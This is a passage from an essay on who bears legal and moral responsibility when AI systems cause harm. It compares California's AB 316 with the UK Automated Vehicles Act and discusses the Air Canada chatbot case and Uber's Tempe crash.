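Suppose the family of the man who died in the emergency department sued a Californian hospital. Under AB 316, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the program had ranked him too low on its own. It could still blame the nurse, who saw that he looked unwell and went on to the next patient. This might not save the hospital money, since employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence. But if the family also sued the company that made the program, the company would have a strong reason to blame her. AB 316 therefore still lets defendants shift blame to the nurse, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

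The British Act deals with that problem directly, though only for cars. It creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for someone who is in a position to control a vehicle but is letting an authorised self-driving feature control it. She commits no offence through the way the car drives, so she is not guilty of careless or dangerous driving if it runs a red light or hits a pedestrian. Instead, the company responsible for the feature answers to a regulator, which can penalise it or withdraw the authorisation.

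Her protection ends once the car has signalled her to take over and she has had time to do so. She is then responsible for the driving again. The protection also doesn't cover duties that don't depend on who is driving, such as making sure the car is insured.

| | California's AB 316 | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of case | Civil lawsuits | Mainly criminal prosecutions for how a car drives |
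| Whom it affects | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | The person who could take over an authorised car |
| What it does | Removes the excuse that the AI acted autonomously | Protects her while the car drives itself |
| What remains open | Causation, foreseeability and other people's fault | Failing to take over when the car asks, and duties other than driving |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Law since May 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

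A country could adopt both rules without conflict, because one prevents people who have control from avoiding responsibility by blaming a machine, and the other protects a person who has given control to a machine with the state's approval.

The immunity does not determine who compensates the victim. Under a separate British law from 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to wait for proof of who was to blame. The law also applies a form of tracing, because the insurer does not have to compensate the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

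The British Act would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because both would still count as drivers under British law. Vasquez was supervising an experimental system that no one had authorised to drive without a human monitor, and McGee was using a system that he had to supervise at all times. The Act distinguishes sharply between driving and not driving, so it does least for people who supervise a system while it drives. They remain fully responsible in law, even though people are bad at this kind of supervision.

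Even if the Act makes her immune from prosecution, onlookers may still blame her, as participants did in the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, and she could lose friends over a crash.

### What companies admit and what they change

Companies usually say different things before and after a dispute reaches court. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada says it also offered a C$200 coupon. This was close to taking responsibility, but the airline would not pay the refund, and its formal response to the claim denied all of Moffatt's allegations.

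Uber later took more responsibility in practice than any court required. It commissioned an outside review, created a safety department, and put a second operator back in each car. New cameras alerted any operator who looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also stopped delaying its system's emergency braking and changed its radar's frequency so that the Volvo's own emergency braking could stay on while Uber's system was driving.

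Before the crash in Tempe, Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid radar interference, a problem it solved within nine months of the crash by changing the radar. Tests suggest that the braking system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Uber could have reduced the risk, but it relied on a single operator to catch whatever the software missed.

American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove earlier negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. This rule is sensible for trials, where evidence of a repair could cost a company a great deal of money, but it does not bind anyone making a moral judgement. A repair shows what was possible, though not that the company should have seen the need for it sooner.

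Kiener's account of answerability calls for an explanation to the people harmed, which neither a repair nor a payment provides. Uber's settlement compensated Herzberg's family, but the NTSB, not Uber, published a detailed account of the company's decisions. Tesla explained itself at length in its motion, but to a judge, in an attempt to overturn a verdict. A company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible to a victim's family, even if some of its staff would like to say more.

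The hospital in the nurse's case would face the same pressure. Its lawyers might advise managers to abolish the countersignature rule quietly and not mention it when they meet the family. The next patient would be safer, but the nurse would still be the only person the family had heard from, and they would not know that the rule had made it harder for her to help their relative.
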